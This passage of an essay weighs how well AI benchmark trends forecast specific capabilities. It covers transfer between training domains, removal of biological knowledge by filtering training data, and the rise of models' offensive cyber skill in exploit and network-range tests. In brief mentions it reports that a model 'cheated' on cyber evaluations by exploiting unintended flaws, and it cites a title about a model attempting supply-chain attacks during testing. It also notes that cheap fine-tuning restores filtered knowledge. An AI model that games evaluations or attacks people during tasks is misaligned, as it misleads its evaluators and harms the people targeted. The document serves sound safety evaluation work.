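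In 2026 researchers extended the ECI from one number to four. Part of their motive was to put people on the same scale as models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do about as well as guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single number can produce both orderings. In the extended version, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

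where the θs are a test-taker's four abilities, the λs are how much each ability counts on that benchmark, d is the difficulty, g is the score from pure guessing, and σ is the same S-curve as in the ECI. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them:

- Fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from GPQA, hard mathematics, and tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons.
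- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as freelance projects and software engineering.
- Legacy question answering, from older tests that developers have mostly stopped using.

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit better than a single index did, by about 1,000 points on the researchers' accuracy measure, with a margin of error of 33. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against one dimension. But some of the gain probably comes from the human test-takers, whom a single index was bound to misplace, so the result doesn't show how much four abilities would improve predictions for AI models alone.

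The axes are less reliable. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers got consistent axes only after they required the statistical model to rate experts at least as high as non-experts on every skill, and made it favor fits in which each release in a model family improves on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the answer to whether capabilities rise together. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

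The formula also adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This is wrong for something like a cyberattack that fails if any required skill is missing. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. A compromise between the two versions worked only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. With 6% of the data, these results are weak evidence about whether real tasks need every skill, but this kind of model can't yet supply the joint probabilities needed to forecast such an attack.

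### Newer models are better at almost everything

Any two things that improve over time will be correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. This matters for AI capabilities because models improve very fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch points out that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. For example, a set of models ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will rank in much the same order on a chemistry test as on a chess test.

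In Krakauer's figures, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Two tests with those percentages would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if only time connected them.

Newer models reliably score higher on some benchmarks but not on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models at its largest computing budget per task. Its reported correlations imply that, ignoring ties, the newer model did better in about 97% of pairs on cybersecurity challenges, but in only about 53% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

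Models that score higher than their release date predicts on one test also tend to do so on others. Subtracting the predicted scores removes the shared trend, and in Krakauer's data the average correlation after this adjustment was still 0.71, although the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. These samples suggest that capabilities are linked by more than release date or model size, but that the raw correlations overstate the link.

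Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialize in reasoning, but there is too little data to tell. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, however, and three components can reproduce any four models' scores exactly. When Krakauer added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the share stayed above 90%.

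Forecasters need to know how errors in predicted arrival dates are correlated, and even the adjusted figures don't measure that. Suppose two skills improved on such a regular schedule that everyone knew one would arrive in 2028 and the other in 2030. Scores on the two skills would be almost perfectly correlated across models, but there would be no errors in the dates to correlate. A joint forecast depends on whether the skills speed up and slow down together. Comparing models released at the same time helps a little, because it shows whether the same developers pull ahead on both skills. But arrival dates depend on the best model in the world, and there is only one history of how the best models improved.

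Progress has clearly sped up at least once. Since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Epoch publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering, but they can't show whether every skill sped up by the same amount. The method scales each of them to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

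### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

When Epoch applied PCA to its benchmark scores, a second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic made the five models with the highest values, while OpenAI made the five with the lowest.

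Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

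AI capabilities have seemed to rise separately at some times and together at others. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

Claudiness is a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Claude. The maths gap may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general ECI. General ability may eventually have raised the maths scores, or Anthropic may have started to spend more on maths, and we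 can't tell which from the scores alone. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world, but developers might buy this data because it improves other skills too.

The real world is probably somewhere between deep and contingent, and where it falls matters more for forecasting than the exact size of the first component. In a deep world, the order in which capabilities emerge depends mainly on their difficulty, and a correlation found in past models should remain reliable. In a contingent world, the order depends on budgets, and the same correlation could disappear within a year if developers lost interest in one of the skills. A developer could also raise a safety-relevant capability without raising a dangerous one, which would be much harder in a deep world.

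Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether their scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Experiments that change the training of otherwise identical models avoid this problem.

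## Does training for one capability produce others?

Suppose that a developer trains a model on maths problems and its programming gets better. To find out whether the maths was responsible, researchers need a second model for comparison, with the same base model, number of examples and computing power, because a difference in any of these could raise the programming score without any help from the maths. For a training domain A and a test domain B,

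effect of A on B = score on B after training on A − score on B after equal training on something unrelated

Most studies subtract the base model's score instead. This avoids a second training run, but it counts every benefit of extra training as transfer, even learning to put the answer in the place the grading program reads.

A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but not fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. Early transfer experiments often changed the pretraining. For example, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) and *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) both measured how computer code in the pretraining data affects performance on other tasks. Most of the newer experiments change the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to repeat.

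### What maths training does to other skills

Two common ways to fine-tune a model on maths are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts the problems itself and gets a reward when its answer is right. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compares the two methods on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The copies trained on the same maths problems, and the supervised copy imitated solutions from a larger model.

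| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

RL and imitation both made the model far better at maths, but RL raised its programming score by 11 points while imitation lowered it by 8. Imitation also made the model much worse at following instructions. A forecaster who knows only that a developer will train a model on maths therefore can't say whether the model will get better or worse at programming.

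RL seems to change a model less than imitation does. On reasoning tasks outside maths, the model's internal activity moved about half as far from the base model's after RL as after imitation. This is consistent with the scores, but it doesn't prove that the smaller change protected the other skills.

The planning score rose by more than 50 points under both methods, probably because the base model often failed to answer in a form that the test could score, and either kind of training fixed this. Training on maths problems is unlikely to have improved the model's planning that much.

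Imitation may do less harm when a model trains on its own attempts. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a small model wrote its own answers and learned from a teacher model's feedback on them. Training on programming improved its scores on all four maths tests, and training on maths improved programming in a second pair of models. But a teacher can pass on general habits along with the subject, and the experiments don't isolate what caused the gains.

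### Learning something new or showing what is already there

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller relative of Huan's model, on 5,000 examples from one domain at a time. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
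|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Judging by the maths column, training on almost anything improves performance in maths. Training on the logic problems, which all involve working out who is lying, helped nearly as much as training on maths itself, so most of the gain probably had little to do with the subject.

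No model in the experiment trained on unrelated material, but the puzzle training can serve as a rough control. The final maths score was 58.4% after puzzle training and 66.3% after maths training. So only about 8 points of the 26-point gain can be attributed to studying maths, and even that figure is uncertain because the four runs' first maths scores differed by up to 5 points.

Another problem with the science column is that the model scored worse than guessing even after maths training. The science test, GPQA, offers four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, presumably because it often gave no usable answer, and maths training raised its score by 9 points to 19.6%.

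By contrast, the model reached 97.7% on the logic test after training on logic, but no more than 32.9% after training on anything else.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 examples from each of six domains. The models improved at maths, programming and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output mainly when trained on data from the same domain. Scores also rose less on harder tests than on easier ones in the same domain.

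Both teams suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. Base models are trained on a great deal of maths, code and science, so nearly any RL may bring out skills they already have. In that case, much of this "transfer" isn't a new capability. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier studies in which even random rewards improved maths scores, which is strong evidence that scores can rise without the model learning any maths.

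Training on a skill's own data can apparently produce a new ability. After RL on all six domains, Cheng's models solved logic grid puzzles that their base models failed to solve even in many attempts.

The size and direction of transfer also depend on details that forecasts are unlikely to include, such as the difficulty of the training problems and the order in which subjects are taught. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of maths problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. In Yang's experiments, a model that trained on science and then on maths dropped from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test, while a model trained in the opposite order scored 40.8%.

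Training on all the domains together avoids some of this interference. Cheng's mixed-domain models generally matched or beat the single-domain models, but the comparison isn't equal because the mixed-domain models trained on six times as much data in total.

### From office work to software

The best evidence for useful transfer comes from larger models and longer tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as searching documents, editing spreadsheets and arranging schedules, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on new office tasks rose from 10% to 27.5%, so the gain in software was about a third as large.

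The model also ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts at the software tasks, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Ritchie and colleagues think it learned to keep track of its goals and check its results, which would help in either job.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. There was only one training run, and no comparison model that received the same amount of other training. The training also began with 3,000 solutions from another company's model, Kimi K2.6, which might have taught the model good working habits unrelated to office tasks. The researchers also work for Surge AI, the company that built the tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same training set-up, reports gains on two software benchmarks. Those gains make it less likely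 that the result is a quirk of SWE-Bench Pro, but they don't make up for the lack of a comparison model.

The same company's researchers then trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks. The model gained 20 points on one benchmark by solving five of 20 tasks instead of one, so the exact size of that gain means little, but the improvement across the benchmarks as a group was far too large to be chance. The training and the tests were both programming, so the results show transfer to new formats and longer projects but don't show whether the training helps with other professions.

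The untrained model's failures are more informative than the scores. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It usually could do the job but dropped a requirement, or tested only the cases its code could handle. After training, it was more careful. For example, it had to write a program that solved a two-dimensional physics equation, with no correct answers to check against. It made up a problem with a known solution and tested the program on that, although no training task had involved such equations.

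Better habits of this kind could raise scores in many fields at once, but they would help much less in fields where the model lacks the required knowledge.

It is hard to guess in advance which training will transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training AI agents on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing game, prepared them for a simulated science laboratory better than training them in a more realistic household simulation. Transfer correlated with how much information the agent had to take in and how much planning the task needed, but hardly with how similar the tasks looked. Adding information to the training tasks without changing anything else also improved transfer, so the link with information is more than a correlation.

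Transfer between scientific fields can be accidental. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tests agents that improve by saving lessons from earlier tasks. After practising on chemistry, one system improved by 0.2% on chemistry and 7.3% on physics. The physics gain came from two tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data, where a rule the system had learned about checking its predictions happened to apply. Another system got slightly worse overall whichever of the four sciences it practised on.

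### Taking knowledge out

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by removing part of the training data and seeing which other capabilities get worse. If a single ability produced all of a model's capabilities, it should be difficult to remove one without weakening the others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on a full dataset and some on a dataset without documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. They then tested the models on harmless questions related to biological weapons. They first had to remove easy shortcuts from the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice version.

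The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and their multiple-choice scores fell too. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology.

When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, however, the filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use text about biology, so a filtered model with a search engine may be nearly as capable as an unfiltered one if the information is online.

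Further training on the missing material is slower. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, typically failed within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one 10,000-step run at only about $50. Good data may be the bigger expense, since the questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to produce.

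Filters work better when they remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole-document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and kept their scores in other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology. Fine-tuning could still restore the knowledge, but it took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method. *DETER* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford also found the filter works less well if it starts partway through pretraining.

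A developer can try to confine what a model learns from certain data to removable parts of the model, instead of leaving the data out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined biology to removable parameters, and removing them took away more of the model's biology knowledge than filtering did, for the same loss in other subjects.

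Roland and colleagues evaluated the cybersecurity module by measuring how well the model predicted the text of security research papers. The model had also trained on plenty of ordinary code, so it could be bad at predicting these papers and still be good at finding flaws in software. The result therefore doesn't show whether a developer can remove hacking skills and keep defensive ones. None of these studies removed practice in writing exploits and then tested whether the model could still review code for sabotage.

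Averages can also hide failures. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how mutations affect proteins. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the agreement between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, though it made the models slightly worse at other proteins.

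### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

A model can learn to check its work from texts as different as a proof, a tax return and a repair manual, but it can learn the properties of a particular virus only from text about that virus or something very similar. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this with estimates of how much each pretraining document influenced a model's answers. Factual answers depended heavily on a few specific documents, while reasoning depended less on any single document, and the same documents tended to help with different problems of the same type. A filter can find the documents about a virus, but the documents that teach reasoning don't form a comparable set.

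Propensities also seem hard to remove by filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

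The evidence on reasoning is one-sided because these researchers removed knowledge but only added skills. None of them filtered out a type of reasoning, such as all mathematical proofs or all debugging, and checked whether models still learned it from the remaining data. If models failed to learn that skill but still learned the others, reasoning would be about as removable as facts. The logic results give this some support, since the model remained bad at logic problems until it trained on them.

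The theory would also be in doubt if larger models worked out the missing facts from the science that remained. This hasn't happened at the sizes tested so far. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. The weak effect on influenza proteins may be an early exception, if the model learned enough from other proteins to make up for what was filtered out.

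### Would frontier models behave the same way?

The filtering results are the strongest evidence against what Epoch AI called the "deep" explanation of the general factor, in which a single ability underlies performance on all tasks. The best evidence for it is that careful working habits seem to carry over from one kind of task to another, in models much larger than those in the filtering experiments. Both results could hold if models have some broad skills that help with almost every task and a lot of narrow knowledge that they have to learn piece by piece. In that case, two capabilities that mainly require long, careful work should tend to arrive together, while one that depends on rare knowledge could arrive much later, or not at all if developers withhold the data.

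The exact numbers probably don't apply to the largest models. Nearly all the RL experiments used models from one family, Qwen, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the gains from uninformative rewards are much weaker in other families. Small base models also have a lot to gain from learning to answer properly, which frontier models already do, so a month of extra maths training would probably improve frontier models' science scores less than the small-model results suggest. The general pattern is better supported, since Cheng and colleagues saw it at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

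Filtering shows an encouraging trend as model size increases, but the largest models in the scaling studies had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion. Results also differ on how model size affects the difficulty of restoring knowledge. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to regain it in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in those of Maiwald and colleagues. The difference may come from the amount of training data, which Maiwald and colleagues kept the same for every model and Rathi and Radford increased with model size.

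Frontier developers could answer some of these questions, because they have the compute and several already filter their pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, none of those companies had published precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

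## How well does general progress predict dangerous capabilities?

Outsiders can track how dangerous capabilities change as frontier models improve in general, although they can't retrain those models with one part of the training left out. Cybersecurity offers the most evidence, because a program can usually check whether an attack worked. So far, general progress has predicted the direction of cyber capability well but its timing poorly. Biology is harder to judge, because the risk depends on how much a model helps a person, which researchers have rarely measured.

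### The jump to Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic attributes the increase to general gains, not to explicit training. Carlini and colleagues add that the same gains made the model much better at patching flaws. This fits their explanation, because training aimed only at attacks might not have improved patching.

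Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI also regards the new cyber skills as a by-product of broader gains, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But both companies train their models heavily on code, so the cyber skills could have come mostly from that training.

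The jump looks smaller on tests that give credit for partial success. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash they cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes in tier 1, about 100 in tier 2 and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in tiers 1 and 2, a bit more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also caused a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, which Opus 4.6 never reached.

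*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, and models since Opus 4.6 made some progress towards exploiting them. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so even once with the same tools. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws with a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

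A large increase in successes doesn't require an equally large increase in ability. When successes are rare, the ECI's S-curve is close to exponential, so a model with x more points of capability succeeds about e^(αx) times as often, where α is the benchmark's slope. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, models gain eight points in about seven months. That gain would make successes about five times as common on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only twice as common on one as shallow as WeirdML. Some of the jump from two exploits to 181 may therefore be ordinary progress on a steep test. Forecasters had almost no complete exploits to extrapolate from in February, but they could at least have seen that models were getting closer by also counting partial steps.

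Raw success counts can also include successes that don't measure the skill a benchmark is meant to test. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke in 226 times, but 69 of those attempts used a different flaw from the one in the task. That difference wouldn't matter to a real attacker, but it matters when measuring the intended skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

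### Seven months ahead of trend

To measure the jump, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into a Cyber ECI. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch added them and refitted the whole index. It then held each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

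Mythos Preview reached its score in April 2026, about seven months earlier than the straight-line trend since early 2025 would have predicted, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, with an interval from 1 to 5.

Even after the release, people disagreed about whether there had been a jump. Some were looking at results from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Many benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. The gap became clear once researchers tested the final version and published harder benchmarks.

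A model can be seven months ahead of the cyber trend because it is better at everything than forecasters expected, or because it is unusually good at hacking for its general level. In the first case, forecasters misjudged general progress, but they could have predicted the model's cyber score if they had known its general score in advance. In the second, the link between general and cyber capability was itself unreliable. Epoch's figure compares cyber scores with dates, so it can't separate the two explanations.

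A better test is to compare a model's Cyber ECI with its general ECI, both of which Epoch AI publishes. This can reveal a model that is unusually good at hacking, or a sudden jump in one field. But Epoch rescales the Cyber ECI, as it does its other domain indices, so the comparison can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

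The evidence for a jump is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

Spending also rose sharply during those months. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits to defenders who used the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody has published that comparison. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

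Before Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers had reportedly checked their code with several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few serious flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

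Mythos Preview seems better at sorting real flaws from false alarms. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Epoch thinks the model raises few false alarms partly because it is good at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. If so, a developer who removed this offensive skill would also lose some of the defensive benefit.

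OpenAI's next large upgrade was also uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of individual skills, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Evasion improved least even though it had the most room to improve. Even a perfect forecast of Astra's overall cyber score would therefore have been a bad forecast of its skill at evasion.

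### How fast is cyber capability growing?

AISI measures cyber progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons,

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time.

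In November 2025, AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government publicized in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

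The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving out a single model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure the upper limit of its abilities.

The result also depends on how many tokens a model may use on each task, which AISI originally capped at 2.5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the cap to 50 million and found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. At that slope, the doubling time would be 1 ÷ 1.6, or 63%, as long, falling from 4.7 months to about 2.9. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. The larger budget also raised the best models' estimated horizon from about two hours to 14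 hours.

These choices make a large difference to any predicted date. Rearranging the curve gives the number of months until models can handle a task of length T:

months = d × log₂(T ÷ h₀)

The table applies this to a task that would take an expert a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | From a 2-hour horizon (2.5 million tokens) | From a 14-hour horizon (50 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 35 months | 12 months |
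| 4.7 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 2.9 months | 13 months | 4 months |

According to every entry in the table, models will reach the capability in question, but the wait ranges from four months to almost three years. Given that range, AISI is wise not to present its curve as a prediction.

Other researchers get different doubling times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, estimated 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and its own group of ten security professionals. The unit of measurement affects the doubling time even more than the starting year does. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues measured how much money Anthropic's models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control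 cryptocurrency. For models since Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 0.7 months. But their test contained only 12 contracts, so breaking into one additional valuable contract can raise a model's total a lot even if the model isn't much better at hacking.

Unlike the ECI, time horizons let us compare rates of progress in different fields, because they are always measured in hours of expert work. METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy, tests models on general software engineering. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that time horizons at an 80% success rate have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months it found for cyber at the same success rate. This is probably the best evidence that cyber skill has kept pace with a broader capability over more than one generation of models. However, software engineering and hacking have a lot in common, so the comparison shows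 little about whether a less similar capability would keep pace.

Progress is less regular on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as average scores rose.

### A test that AISI expected to last

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into or take over. It spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and its defences followed many practices that security experts recommend.

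In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the Zero Energy range on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

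AISI knew better than almost anyone how quickly models were improving, and had published the doubling times itself. It correctly expected models to get better at breaking into networks but misjudged how soon they would break into this network. AISI didn't publish an expected date, so we don't know how far off it was.

The success rate went from zero to 100% in one generation and could rise no further, but the models kept improving on time and cost. The median successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Forecasters who track time and cost as well as success can still see progress after a model has passed the test. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show improvement either.

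### Biological knowledge and practical help

Models passed experts on biology knowledge tests some time ago. On AISI's questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, by December 2025 the best models scored far above the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry.

General scientific ability seems to predict these scores fairly well. In the four-ability version of the ECI, tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons fell on the same axis as GPQA and hard mathematics. However, the filtering experiments produced models that kept their general abilities but did no better than chance on questions related to biological weapons.

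A model that can answer the questions may still be of little use in a laboratory. AISI warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the support a PhD researcher could give, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and troubleshoot experiments. The UK government says models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't otherwise have done, but the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier found no significant effect on whether people finished the multi-stage work. Both could be true if 2025 models helped with individual steps, but not enough to get many more people through the whole process.

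Knowledge scores can also rise without any increase in uplift, the extra ability a person gets from the model beyond what they could achieve with other tools. If a model learns a fact that anyone can look up, it scores higher on the test but gives no extra help to someone with a search engine. Uplift can increase while knowledge scores stay the same, for instance if the model gets better at detecting when a novice has misunderstood an instruction.

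### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Measuring uplift directly can take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest using older trials to predict the results for newer models. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

and propose a regression on benchmark scores,

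U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

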